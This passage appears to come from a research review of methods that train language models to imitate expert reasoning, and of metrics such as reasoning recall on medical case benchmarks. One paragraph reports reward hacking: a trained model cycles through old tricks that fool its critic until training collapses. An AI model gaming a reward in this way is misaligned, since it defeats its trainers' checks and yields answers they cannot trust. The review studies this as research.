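| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1% | 48.5% | 53.5% |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama3.1-8B | 47.2% | 43.3% | 48.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-4B | 53.9% | 55.6% | 57.1% |
| MedReason | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4% | 67.1% | 69.2% |
| MedReason | Llama3.1-8B | 79.5% | 77.6% | 82.8% |
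| MedReason | Qwen3-4B | 67.4% | 68.9% | 71.8% |

R-AIRL beat fine-tuning in seven of the nine settings. The large gains are all in school mathematics, where people wrote the expert solutions. Chandra and colleagues also got poor results from fine-tuning on human solutions to these problems, so fine-tuning may be a weak baseline there. On the other two datasets, the gains in the table are at most 1.7 points, and each score has a margin of error of about two points.

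The critic is also useful after training. Fanconi and colleagues had each model answer every question 16 times and kept the response that the critic scored highest. This reranking beat a random choice in 26 of 27 comparisons, by up to 17.4 points. The largest gain went to a model whose training had gone badly. With a reward at every token, Qwen2.5-7B scored only 38.4% on GSM8K, and reranking raised this to 55.7%. The same model reached 85.8% with an end-only reward and no reranking. A majority vote, which needs no critic, can do as well as reranking or better. For a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the same problems, voting among 16 answers added 15.6 points, reranking with an end-only critic added 11.3, and combining the two added 16.4.

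A critic that scores individual tokens might also show where a trace goes wrong. To test this, Fanconi and colleagues planted one error in each of a set of correct GSM8K traces and looked for the sharpest drop in reward. For the best critic, the drop fell within seven tokens of the error 86.1% of the time. Chance would have given about 56%, because that critic scores in blocks of 15 tokens and the traces are short. The result on a stricter test is more impressive, as a critic that scored every token came within one token of the error 65.8% of the time, against about 12% by chance. But the planted errors were swapped operators and altered numbers, much like the mistakes in the critic's training set. The critic may be worse at finding errors that models make naturally, for which the only evidence is a few worked examples.

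R-AIRL sorts model traces only by their answers, which also complicates the claim that it teaches expert reasoning. In the embolism case, model A's false generalisation and model C's sound argument would both go into the good set, because both end in the expert's diagnosis. In a test with a smaller model on GSM8K, accuracy was 31% without this sorting rule and 56% with it, while adding planted mistakes on top changed accuracy by at most two points. When the expert's answer is correct, agreeing with the expert is the same as being correct, so most of the benefit may come from something close to outcome supervision.

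The results for reward placement support the same conclusion, since the end-only reward did best of the three placements in seven of the nine settings. Fanconi and colleagues suggest that frequent scores magnify the critic's mistakes and make training unstable. The critic has read the whole trace by the last token, so an end-only score can still reflect the reasoning, but it can also reflect little more than whether the answer looks right. The true-answer reward did better than R-AIRL in all nine settings, so these results give a developer who can check answers and only wants accuracy no reason to prefer the learned reward.

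### Comparing answers

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) presents RARO, a method that needs only questions and expert answers, not the expert's reasoning. The model writes a reasoning trace and an answer. The critic receives the question and two answers, one from the expert and one from the model, but not the model's trace. It has to pick out the expert's answer or declare a tie.

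The argument for this design starts from an obvious aim, which is to make the expert's answer as probable as possible. For a model that reasons before answering, that probability is a sum over every trace that could lead to the answer, and there are far too many to add up. Inverse reinforcement learning offers a way round. Suppose training rewards the model for its answers but also penalises it for drifting from its original behaviour. The best it can then do is to give an answer $a$ to a question $q$ with probability

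$$\pi^*(a \mid q) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid q)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_\phi(a, q)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, $r_\phi$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. With $\beta = 1$, for example, an answer that starts at 10% and earns a reward 2 higher than every alternative rises to 45%. Cai and colleagues show that the expert's answers then become more probable if the reward changes in the direction

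$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(a,q)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(a,q)]\Big)$$

Training should raise the reward for expert answers and lower it for the model's answers. R-AIRL does the same with reasoning traces.

In practice, one language model plays both roles. As the critic, it earns a reward of 1 for identifying the expert's answer. As the author, it earns 1 if the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's. Each role earns a smaller reward if the critic calls a tie. In the mathematics experiments a tie was worth 0.55 to the critic, so it could expect a higher reward from calling a tie than from choosing an answer whenever it was less than 55% sure. Once the model's answers match the expert's, the critic can only guess, and without ties the reward would depend on luck. Removing the tie option lowered the smallest model's accuracy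 on DeepMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, from 41.3% to 38.6%. Showing the critic one answer at a time, as in the original derivation, lowered it to 36.9%.

Cai and colleagues tested RARO on three tasks. In the first, Countdown, the model combines four numbers to make 24, and the expert answers come from GPT-5. The second, DeepMath, includes example reasoning traces, which they discarded. In the third, the model writes a poem from a short description. Published human poems serve as the expert's work, and GPT-5 is the judge.

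| Task (billions of weights) | Untrained | Fine-tuning on answers | Best method without an answer checker, excluding RARO | RARO | Outcome supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (1.5) | 2.0% | 40.7% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath (7) | 44.2% | 42.3% | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, wins against the human poem (7) | 1.2% | 5.9% | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

RARO came close to outcome supervision on Countdown but fell well short of it on DeepMath. Poetry is closer to the intended use, since no program can check a poem, and RARO showed a large gain over fine-tuning there. However, that gain depends on GPT-5's judgments of the poems, and the rewards and validation scores fluctuated during training.

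The model can also fool the critic. When Cai and colleagues stopped showing the critic answers from earlier in training, the model cycled through old tricks that the critic no longer detected, and training eventually collapsed. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how reward is assigned. The critic explains its choices, but Cai and colleagues could not extract a stable set of criteria from these explanations, and its preferences could differ greatly between stages of training.

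For mathematics, RARO prompts the critic to pick the correct answer rather than the one an expert wrote. In a published example, the critic works out an integral itself and picks the answer that matches its result. Training a critic to do this successfully amounts to building an answer checker. The comparison does not favour the expert's way of reaching the answer, so RARO can produce useful reasoning that differs from the expert's.

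The Countdown traces show that the trained model can reach a correct answer through invalid reasoning. The model learned to try a combination, notice that it missed 24 and try another, which the fine-tuned model did not do. But in one published trace it computes results of 36 and 50 and labels both "too low", and it tries the same failed combination three times before finding a correct one. The false labels make the trace invalid by the definition used here, even though its answer has the same value as any correct expert answer. The method never uses the expert's reasoning, so that reasoning could not have corrected the labels.

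### Comparing actions

Some experts produce no explanations at all. A poker-solving program, for example, can compute a nearly unbeatable strategy for a small game, but its output is a table of probabilities: in this position, fold 60% of the time and call 40%. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind procedure cloning, set out in *LeAct* to recover reasoning from such actions. The method works in rounds:

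1. The prompt gives the model a position and a rough description of the expert's strategy, such as "mostly fold with occasional calls", and asks why this strategy is best. The model writes eight explanations.
2. For each explanation, the method compares how probable the model makes the expert's action with and without that explanation in view.
3. It keeps up to two explanations that raise the probability, and fine-tunes the model to write them, followed by the expert's exact action probabilities, when it sees only the position.

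If $x$ is the position, $y$ the expert's action and $z$ the explanation, the score in step 2 is

$$\Delta(z) = \log p_\theta(y \mid x, z) - \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

An explanation that raises the probability of folding from 0.40 to 0.60 scores +0.41 and is a candidate for training. One that lowers it from 0.40 to 0.30 scores −0.29, and the method discards it. When the expert mixes several actions, the score is an average weighted by the expert's probabilities. The method therefore uses the comparison with the expert to filter training examples, not as a reward in a reinforcement learning algorithm.

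The table shows exploitability on five games. Exploitability is roughly how much a perfect opponent could win against the model's strategy, so lower is better. "Self-selected traces" is a standard alternative in which the model reasons without seeing the expert's action and trains on the attempts that came closest to that action.

| Game (positions) | Copying actions only | Self-selected traces | LeAct |
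|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker, small (4,032) | 0.003 | 0.087 | 0.016 |
| Leduc poker, medium (47,040) | 0.024 | 0.319 | 0.037 |
| Leduc poker, large (79,872) | 0.498 | 0.501 | 0.092 |
| Liar's Dice (24,576) | 0.018 | 0.156 | 0.002 |
| Three-player Leduc (13,878; a related measure) | 0.773 | 0.473 | 0.005 |

Copying actions without any reasoning worked best on the small and medium versions of two-player Leduc, where the model could apparently memorise the solver's table. LeAct did much better on the largest version. In Flop Hold'em, which has about a billion positions, it beat the action-copying model by 60 thousandths of a big blind per hand, give or take 13, over 50,000 hands. (The big blind is a forced bet that sets the scale of the game.)

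Yang and colleagues also tested LeAct on a simulated robot that stacks cubes, using successful attempts by three commercial language models as the expert. On tasks that none of the three had solved, LeAct scored 0.578 for the share of cubes in the right place, against 0.398 for copying actions and 0.482 for the model that LeAct started from. On familiar tasks, a typical single attempt by the LeAct model placed 35% of the cubes, down from 54% before this training, although its best attempt out of 64 improved.

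The filter explains only part of LeAct's advantage. LeAct trains the model on the expert's exact action probabilities, while the self-selection method trains it on its own actions. When Yang and colleagues swapped these targets in medium Leduc, exploitability rose from 0.16 to 1.06 for LeAct and from 0.44 to 1.03 for self-selection. Filtered explanations therefore worked better than self-selected traces when the target was the expert's action probabilities, but worse when it was the model's own actions.

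### Whether the recovered reasoning is the expert's

Yang and colleagues describe their explanations as the reasoning behind the expert's action, which the expert cannot put into words. This is hard to accept when the expert is a poker solver. Such a solver arrives at its strategy by going through the game repeatedly and adjusting its probabilities towards the choices that would have done better. One published explanation is that the player's card does not match the shared card, and that the opponent, who bet after the player had declined to, probably has a strong hand. A person might justify folding this way, but the solver's calculation involves no such statements.

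The 8-billion-weight model was not good enough at these games to write useful explanations unaided, so Yang and colleagues first trained it on examples from much larger language models, including Claude, Gemini and GPT-5. The style of reasoning comes from these larger models and the decisions come from the solver.

The filter does not close this gap, because it measures whether an explanation helps the student model predict the action, and an explanation can do that by revealing the action. Yang and colleagues leave the exact probabilities out of the prompt to discourage this, and they report that explanations that quoted the solver's numbers scored lower on average than those that did not. But in the variant that trained on the model's own actions, 93.6% of the explanations simply restated the expert's strategy.

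The full derivation contains a safeguard that the practical method drops. In theory, each explanation should count in proportion to

$$\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x, z)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)} \times \frac{p_\theta(z \mid x)}{q(z \mid x, y)}$$

The first fraction is the exponential of $\Delta$. In the second, $q$ is the probability of writing the explanation when the prompt reveals the expert's action, so the fraction is small for explanations that the model would write only with hindsight. Suppose one explanation multiplies the action's probability by 1.5 but is ten times more likely when the prompt reveals the action, so its full weight is 0.15. Another multiplies the probability by only 1.2 but is equally likely either way, so its full weight is 1.2. The full formula gives the second explanation eight times the weight of the first, while LeAct ranks the first higher. Yang and colleagues omit the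 second fraction because it is difficult to compute, and argue that it varies too little between explanations of the same action to affect the ranking much.

The reasoning LeAct recovers is better described as the student's justification of the expert's action. It resembles the explanations given by Nisbett and Wilson's participants, who knew what they had done and supplied a plausible cause. Such a justification can still be valid and help the student play well. Researchers can also test it with a solver. If the explanation for folding is that the player's card does not match the shared card, they can give the solver the same position with a matching card and see whether it stops folding. Passing many tests like this would show that the explanation identifies features that the solver's decisions depend on, but not that the solver reasons in those terms.

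### From matching steps to matching answers

The table orders the four methods by how closely the scoring follows the expert's reasoning.

| Method | What is compared with the expert | How the model's reasoning affects its score | Needs expert reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRL | The wording of each step | Steps count; the monologue does not | Yes |
| R-AIRL | The whole trace, through a critic | Everything counts, but answers decide which model traces are good examples | Yes |
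| LeAct | The action | A trace counts if it makes the expert's action more probable | No |
| RARO | The final answer | Only through the answer it leads to | No |

SRL is the only one of the four methods that directly rewards fidelity to the expert's reasoning, which it measures by how closely the model's text matches the expert's. R-AIRL is closer to rewarding correct answers than its trace-matching objective suggests, because of its sorting rule and its preference for rewards given only at the end. LeAct and RARO can learn from experts who never explain themselves because they don't use the expert's explanation, which also means they can't train a model to follow it.

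Each method would treat the three models in the embolism case differently. SRL would reward model B for its first three steps because they repeat the expert's reasons, whatever diagnosis followed. R-AIRL would treat B's trace as a bad example and A's and C's as good ones. LeAct might keep B's three reasons, which do point towards a clot, once someone removed the wrong conclusion. A good RARO critic would judge models A and C each tied with the expert, and would not detect that one of them had reasoned from a false generalisation.

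The published results don't show which method makes a model reason most like its expert, because none of the four groups measured whether the trained model's reasons had become more like the expert's. The groups mainly reported correct answers, bugs fixed, judgements of poems and games won.

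## Measuring how closely a model follows the expert

To tell whether training has brought a model's reasons closer to an expert's, researchers must score how well the two match. String similarity, which SRL uses as its reward, penalises synonyms and changes little when the word "no" is added or removed. Wu and colleagues instead compare the reasons, using a second language model to decide which ones match.

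### Recall and what it leaves out

Wu and colleagues call their measure reasoning recall. For case $i$, let $R_i$ be the set of reasons the expert gave and $T_i$ the set of reasons in the model's trace. The score for the case, and the average over $N$ cases, are

$$c_i = \frac{|R_i \cap T_i|}{|R_i|} \qquad\qquad RR = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i$$

In the invented embolism case, where the expert cited the recent surgery, the swollen calf and the clear X-ray, model B scores 3/3 and models A and C score 0/3.

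Recall depends only on how many of the expert's reasons appear in the trace, so a model can raise its score by writing more. Suppose a textbook lists 40 findings and alternative diagnoses that might matter in a breathless patient, including the expert's three reasons. A model that copies $k$ of the 40 at random matches an average of $3k/40$ reasons, so its expected recall is $k/40$. Expected recall is 0.10 for four items, 0.50 for 20 and 1 for the whole list, even if the model cannot identify which items matter.

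Precision, the share of the model's reasons that the expert also gave, exposes this trick:

$$p_i = \frac{|R_i \cap T_i|}{|T_i|}$$

The trace with all 40 items has a precision of 3/40, or 0.075, because only 3 of its items match the expert's. But precision can also be low because the model found good reasons the expert never wrote down. Wu and colleagues measure only recall because case reports do not always include every reason.

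Recall also counts every reason equally, so leaving out the decisive one lowers the score no more than leaving out a minor one. An expert could correct this by weighting the reasons. The last column below gives the swollen calf a weight of 3 and the other two reasons a weight of 1 each.

| Trace | Recall | Precision | Weighted recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0/3 | 0/1 | 0/5 |
| Model B | 3/3 | 3/3 | 5/5 |
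| Model C | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/5 |
| All 40 possibilities | 3/3 | 3/40 | 5/5 |
| Surgery and X-ray only | 2/3 | 2/2 | 2/5 |
| Surgery and calf only | 2/3 | 2/2 | 4/5 |

Neither precision nor weighting changes the order of the three models: B still comes first, with A and C tied.

### Turning case reports into lists of reasons

Wu and colleagues built the MedCaseReasoning dataset from 98,994 open-access case reports. They kept the 28,313 that contained the word "differential", which usually signals a discussion of alternative diagnoses. The language model o4-mini then split each report into the patient's presentation, the author's reasons and the final diagnosis. It also graded the reports, and Wu and colleagues dropped those with presentations that lacked detail, fewer than two plausible alternatives or no stated diagnosis. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked the remaining cases against the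 original articles, and 14,489 passed.

The training set has 13,092 cases and the test set has 897. Each test case had to score at least 4 out of 5 both for how openly the author explained the reasoning and for how much the diagnosis depended on combining several findings. Four physicians reviewed 100 randomly chosen cases. They found no invented details in 98%, a diagnosis a reader could reasonably infer in 92%, and relevant reasons that matched the report in 93%.

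The instructions to o4-mini largely determine what counts as a reason. It must list every alternative diagnosis in the article and why the author considered or rejected it, with a supporting quotation. It therefore often produces a list of rejected diagnoses rather than an argument for the right one. For example, one patient developed psychosis after a liver transplant and was diagnosed with schizophrenia. The three expert reasons rule out a recurrence of the patient's liver disease, a side effect of the transplant drug tacrolimus, and other causes such as substance use. Recall on this dataset therefore depends heavily on whether the model considers the same alternatives as the author.

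Some of the expert reasons also rely on information the model isn't given. In the one case that Wu and colleagues print in full, the diagnosis is a rare breast tumour, and both expert reasons depend on how its cells look or stain under a microscope. The text given to the model mentions neither feature, reports a biopsy that showed a more common early cancer, and ends when the patient chooses surgery. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some unsolvable cases remain in the dataset.

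### The judge and the choice of trace

A model judge, again o4-mini, compares the expert's list with the trace and records the matches. It is instructed to count "the patient has a fever" as matching "the patient has a fever due to a viral infection", so a reason can match even if the trace adds a further claim to it, whether true or false.

One physician checked 89 of the judge's decisions, drawn from 33 cases, and found 84 right. This is good agreement, but the physician was reviewing the judge's decisions rather than grading from scratch, which makes it easier to let a doubtful match pass. Occasional random errors matter little over 897 cases, but 89 decisions are too few to rule out a consistent bias, such as leniency towards long traces, which would matter more.

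The choice of trace also affects the score. Each model answers every case ten times, but Wu and colleagues score only one trace per case. They pick it at random from the responses with the correct diagnosis, or from all ten if none is correct. A model that finds the right diagnosis more often therefore has its recall measured on more successful traces.

### Newer scores

In 2025, the most accurate model that Wu and colleagues tested was OpenAI's o3. It diagnosed 47.0% of cases correctly on one attempt, and 64.5% correctly at least once in ten attempts. They could not measure its recall because OpenAI does not release its full reasoning traces. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest recall, at 64.2%. It diagnosed 32.0% of cases correctly on one attempt, and 48.0% correctly at least once in ten.

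Scores have risen since then. Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026) report single-attempt accuracies of 55.0% for GPT-5.0 and 52.5% for DeepSeek-V4 in *MedGuideX*. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports 66.0% for GPT-5 mini in its tests of a multi-agent method. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models on a range of open-ended medical tests in *Medmarks* and still found MedCaseReasoning among the hardest. Newer models now exist. The studies use different judges, so small differences between their scores mean little.

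Recall and accuracy also move in different directions in the newer results. *MultiDx* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the one behind SRL, tests several systems on 300 of the 897 test cases. The table combines some of its results with those of Shen and colleagues, who used all 897.

| System | Source | Recall | First diagnosis correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Deng, Lin and colleagues | 63.8% | 28.4% |
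| DeepSeek-R1 | Deng, Lin and colleagues | 64.8% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with a "deep research" method | Deng, Lin and colleagues | 55.7% | 41.6% |
| MultiDx, also built on DeepSeek-R1 | Deng, Lin and colleagues | 66.2% | 42.0% |
| MedGuideX-9B | Shen and colleagues | 62.8% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5.0 | Shen and colleagues | 50.8% | 55.0% |

Adding the research method to DeepSeek-R1 raised its accuracy by 5.6 points but lowered its recall by 9.1 points. GPT-5.0 was much more accurate than MedGuideX-9B, a small model trained on medical guidelines, but gave fewer of the experts' reasons. That comparison may be unfair to GPT-5.0, because its recall presumably reflects only the explanation it wrote. Wu and colleagues declined to score o3 from its written explanation alone.

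In other tests, too, models are better at naming a diagnosis than at weighing the alternatives. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) tested 32 models on 20 complex blood-cancer cases. The models averaged 66.6% for diagnosis and 43.6% for reasoning about alternative diagnoses, the weakest area for every model.

Scores depend on the cases as well as the model. On another benchmark, *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) reports that GPT-5's fact recall was 68% in neurology and 49% in dermatology. Gemma-3-4B, a far smaller model, reached 48% in neurology. A recall of 50% may therefore be good on one set of cases and poor on another.

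### What fine-tuning on expert reasons changed

Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned three small models on the training cases. The expert reasons came as a numbered list, so each model was first told to rewrite them as continuous prose, using every reason and adding none of its own. Because each model did its own rewriting, no stronger model's medical knowledge entered the training text.

| Model | Recall | Accuracy, one attempt | Accuracy, ten attempts |
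|---|---|---|---|
| MedReason-8B | 40.7% → 52.2% | 24.8% → 30.3% | 38.2% → 50.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.1% → 48.5% | 16.1% → 27.8% | 33.2% → 47.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 32.4% → 48.6% | 17.4% → 24.9% | 28.7% → 42.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, not fine-tuned | 64.2% | 32.0% | 48.0% |

All three models improved on both measures. On average, recall rose by 29% and ten-attempt accuracy by 41%, relative to their starting values. (The paper's abstract swaps these two averages.) Accuracy also rose on 302 cases from a separate collection, the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s hospital case conferences, where Llama's ten-attempt accuracy went from 21.2% to 30.8%. Wu and colleagues did not report recall on those cases.

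The two improvements are only loosely related. Llama's ten-attempt accuracy rose by 14.7 points, but its recall rose by only 3.4, and the plausible ranges for recall before and after training overlap. Even this small rise could be a by-product of how Wu and colleagues choose traces. Suppose that, both before and after training, traces with the right diagnosis contain 60% of the expert's reasons and other traces contain 37%. Llama's higher accuracy alone would then raise its measured recall from 44.6% to 48.0%.

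After fine-tuning, MedReason-8B passed DeepSeek-R1 in ten-attempt accuracy, 50.1% to 48.0%, but the share of the experts' reasons it gave was 12 percentage points lower. The accuracy lead is within the margin of error, and DeepSeek-R1 remained more accurate with one attempt and with five.

Across models, recall correlated with accuracy at 0.71 and with trace length at 0.79. The reported p-values imply that each correlation was calculated from only about eight models. Recall may rise with length because models list more possibilities, or because models that think a case through more carefully also write more.

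The psychosis case shows that a trace's recall can improve while its reasoning remains unsound. Llama's trace matched one of the three expert reasons before fine-tuning and all three afterwards. But the new trace also rules out transplant rejection caused by missed medication because the patient's tacrolimus level was low. Missed doses would cause a low level, so this finding should make that diagnosis more likely. The error doesn't lower the model's score because transplant rejection is not on the expert's list.

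### Separating the reasons from the answers

Wu and colleagues did not train any model on the diagnoses alone. They trained their models on about 13,000 cases with the correct diagnosis attached, many of them rare, and this could have raised accuracy even without the expert's reasons. The experiment therefore cannot show how much the reasons contributed.

In *MERLIN-DDx*, Frick, Fast and colleagues (2026) ran the missing comparison on 10,400 hospital admissions. Three language models wrote reasoning traces for each admission, and a program kept the traces whose answers agreed well enough with a medical encyclopedia and the patient's recorded diagnoses. The researchers then trained one set of models on the diagnosis codes and these traces, and another on the same cases with only the codes. The table gives macro-F1, an accuracy score out of 100 that counts rare diagnoses as heavily as common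 ones.

| Model size (billions of weights) | Before training | Codes only | Codes and traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 3.5 | 10.4 |
| 8 | 5.0 | 11.3 | 13.0 |
| 14 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 18.2 |
| 32 | 13.1 | 16.6 | 20.9 |

Traces helped at every size, but the codes alone produced a large part of the gain. At 8 billion weights, the size closest to the models in MedCaseReasoning, the codes accounted for 6.3 of the 8.0 points. On a version of the score dominated by common diagnoses, the 8-billion-weight model scored higher without traces (44.1) than with them (39.8).

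Language models wrote these traces, so the result does not show how much a physician's reasons would add. Given this result, though, some of the improvement in MedCaseReasoning probably came from the diagnoses alone. Frick and colleagues also had clinicians rate written justifications from 42 admissions without knowing how the justifications had been produced. Filtering for agreement with the reference did not improve the justifications, although stricter filtering made the trained models more accurate.

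### Matching steps in order

Recall does not depend on the order of the reasons, which can matter when the expert is following a definite strategy. In an invented puzzle, Fay is a cat, every cat is a reptile, every reptile is blue, and the solver must decide whether Fay is blue. A "bottom-up" solver starts from the fact that Fay is a cat and concludes first that she is a reptile, then that she is blue. A "top-down" solver starts from the question, notes that Fay is blue if she is a reptile and that she is a reptile if she is a cat, and ends at the known fact. Both arguments are valid and use the same statements, so they may get the same recall score.

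McGinness and Baumgartner (2025), in *Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls*, asked models to follow such strategies on puzzles of this kind. Software translated each trace into a standard list of statements, and a program compared the list with the prescribed proof:

1. Look at the first remaining step in each list.
2. If the two steps match, cross both off. If they differ, cross off only the model's step.
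3. Repeat until one list runs out. The trace passes if every step of the prescribed proof has gone.

If the prescribed steps are 1, 2, 3, a trace with the steps 1, 5, 2, 3 passes because the test allows extra steps. The trace 2, 1, 3 fails because no step 2 follows step 1. McGinness and Baumgartner call a passing trace "faithful", but the test measures fidelity to a strategy and does not show whether the steps influenced the answer.

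The tested models date from December 2023 and August 2024. They followed the bottom-up strategy best, and traces with correct reasoning were more likely to end in the right answer. Models could also answer correctly without showing any reasoning. Without a prescribed strategy, GPT-4 typically replied with only "true" or "false" and was right 83% of the time. When told to work top-down, it was right 99% of the time, while the older GPT-3.5 was right 56% of the time, close to guessing.

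The order of reasoning steps is a poor criterion for judging most diagnoses. If an expert diagnosing an embolism mentions the knee surgery before the swollen calf, a model that mentions them in the opposite order would fail the test, although the difference wouldn't matter to a physician. The test suits tasks in which the order is part of what the expert is teaching, such as a proof method or a safety checklist.

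### Guidelines as programs

Clinical guidelines offer a standard that does not depend on one physician's account of one case. Shen and colleagues used language models to turn 841 guidelines from US sources into 2,793 short programs. Each program takes facts about a patient, $X$, and works through a series of conditions to a recommended action:

$$Y = f(X)$$

The conditions the program passes through serve as the reference reasoning. Researchers can also rerun the program on altered facts to test whether a model changes its recommendation when it should.

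Suppose an invented guideline says to arrange an urgent lung scan for any breathless patient who has had recent surgery or has a swollen calf. Deleting the surgery from the embolism case should not change the model's recommendation to scan, since the calf is still swollen, but deleting the breathlessness should remove it. A model that had merely learned to associate surgery with scans would wrongly stop recommending the scan when the surgery was deleted.

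Shen and colleagues wrote 100 test cases from guidelines kept out of training, and made one edit of each kind to every case. They compared the original Qwen3.5-9B with two versions they had trained further. One learned from answers and explanations a larger model wrote after reading the guidelines. The other, MedGuideX-9B, learned from answers the programs computed. The table shows how often each model gave the right action both before and after the edit.

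| Model | Action should stay the same | Action should change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47% | 35% |
| Trained on answers written from the text | 52% | 41% |
| MedGuideX-9B | 59% | 51% |

Two model judges also assessed the written reasoning. A response earned credit only if it identified the decisive facts, applied the right rule, including any exceptions, and reached the right action. MedGuideX-9B chose the right action in 68.3% of all cases, but the judges credited its reasoning in only 58.9% and 60.1%, so some of its correct recommendations had wrong or missing reasons. A medical expert reviewed 50 verdicts by one of the judges and agreed with 47. The judges also accepted sound reasoning that differed from the reference, so this test measures whether the reasoning is valid more than how closely it matches the reference.

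The programs can be wrong too. Shen and colleagues reran them and reproduced every stored answer, which shows that the programs are consistent but not that they match the guidelines. A check of one rule for collecting urine samples from children found that the program could recommend two collection methods where the guideline called for one. The reference actions for the 100 test cases came from another language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, not from physicians.

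MedGuideX-9B reached 62.8% recall on MedCaseReasoning, but this is also hard to attribute to the guideline training because Shen and colleagues don't report the model's recall before training. Two physicians rated its reasoning more complete than GPT-5.0's in 36 of 40 ratings, but Shen and colleagues had chosen the cases to favour MedGuideX.

Shen and colleagues tried adding a training reward for reasoning that a model judge rated as consistent with a relevant guideline. Accuracy on MedCaseReasoning was 37.7%, compared with 41.4% when they rewarded only the right action and format. Accuracy may have been lower because the judge made mistakes or because the retrieved guideline did not fit the question.

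### Rubrics written by experts

A rubric is a list of criteria that an expert writes for a particular case before seeing any answers. Warner and colleagues describe the best-known medical example, OpenAI's HealthBench, in which 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote a separate rubric for each of 5,000 health conversations.

Unlike a worked solution, a rubric can specify which points are essential, which alternatives are acceptable and which errors should lose marks. A simple rubric for the embolism case might give one point for citing sound evidence of a clot and one for diagnosing pulmonary embolism, and deduct one for a false medical claim. Model A would score 0 because its false generalisation cancels the point for its diagnosis. Model B would also score 0 because its false claim that the patient has pneumonia cancels the point for its evidence. Model C would score 2. The rubric ranks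 the best answer highest because its author allowed for evidence that the original expert had not used. For the same reason, a high score does not show that the model reasons like that expert.

A rubric still needs a judge to apply it, and a capable judge may not stick to the expert's standard. Warner and colleagues noticed that some newer models know enough medicine to correct poor reference answers, which they call both a benefit and a problem. It helps when checking whether an answer is right, but a judge that overrules the expert no longer measures agreement with the expert. Their human graders also compared candidate judges for MedCaseReasoning and strongly preferred GPT-5 nano, which neither Wu and colleagues nor Shen and colleagues used.

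### When experts disagree

All these measures treat some reference as correct, but experts sometimes disagree with it. Frick and colleagues asked a clinician to review 350 of their cases, and the clinician's diagnosis agreed with the reference in 77.1% of them. A model that matched this clinician every time would score only 77.1%. On 236 cases that two clinicians reviewed, their agreement with each other was 0.91, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. So much of the mismatch probably comes from the reference, which Frick and colleagues derived from hospital discharge codes, which partly reflect billing practices.

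Experts probably differ more in their reasons than in their diagnoses, since several sound arguments can support the same diagnosis. MedCaseReasoning cannot show how much they differ because it has only one set of reasons per case. Wu and colleagues accept that diagnostic reasoning is subjective, and say that readers should not treat recall as agreement with a single gold standard.

Several independent solutions to the same case would help. Suppose a second expert also diagnoses pulmonary embolism but cites the strain on the right side of the heart, the normal scan a month earlier and the swollen calf. The two experts share one reason, the calf, and have five different reasons between them.

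| | Recall, first expert | Recall, second expert | Better of the two | Recall, all five reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/5 |
| Model B | 3/3 | 1/3 | 3/3 | 3/5 |
| Model C | 0/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/5 |

Adding the second expert's solution lets recall distinguish model C's sound argument from model A's shortcut. Precision also becomes more informative, because two of model C's three reasons now appear on an expert's list, while the trace that copies out all 40 possibilities still has a precision of 5/40. Researchers could also give more weight to reasons that several experts mention, such as the swollen calf. Model B still scores highest, so researchers would need to check the conclusion separately.

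A second expert's solution also provides a human baseline for recall. The second expert's recall of the first expert's reasons is 1/3, so a model that also scored 1/3 against the first expert would match a qualified colleague. Without such a baseline, we can't tell whether DeepSeek-R1's 64.2% is poor or better than most physicians would manage. The physicians who checked MedCaseReasoning typically spent 10 to 20 minutes on each case. At 20 minutes a case, producing a second solution for all 897 test cases would take about 300 hours.

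## Whether the written steps produce the answer

A model with perfect recall on the embolism case has written down all of the expert's reasons, but it may have reached its diagnosis before writing them, and the reasons may be bad. Fidelity only compares the model's text with the expert's, so it cannot detect either problem.

A reader who knows the subject can judge whether each step of a trace is valid, but finding out whether a step influences the answer takes an intervention. Let $x$ be the problem, $z$ the trace and $y$ the model's answer. A researcher can remove or alter step $t$ to get a new trace $z^{(t)}$, and see how the probability of the answer changes:

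$$E_t = p_\theta(y \mid x, z) - p_\theta(y \mid x, z^{(t)})$$

Suppose the expert had written, "The chest X-ray is clear, so the patient has a clot." The conclusion does not follow, because many breathless patients without clots also have clear X-rays. A model trained on this text might still reproduce the sentence word for word and so have perfect fidelity. Suppose also that the model gives pulmonary embolism a probability of 0.97 with or without the sentence in its trace, because recent surgery and sudden breathlessness are enough to produce that estimate. Then $E_t$ is zero, meaning the sentence has no influence on the answer.

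Some researchers use "faithful" in a stronger sense, to mean that the text describes the computation inside the network. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) distinguish this from whether the text constrains the answer, and test only the latter. A trace could pass their test and still describe the network's computation poorly.

### Removing or altering a step

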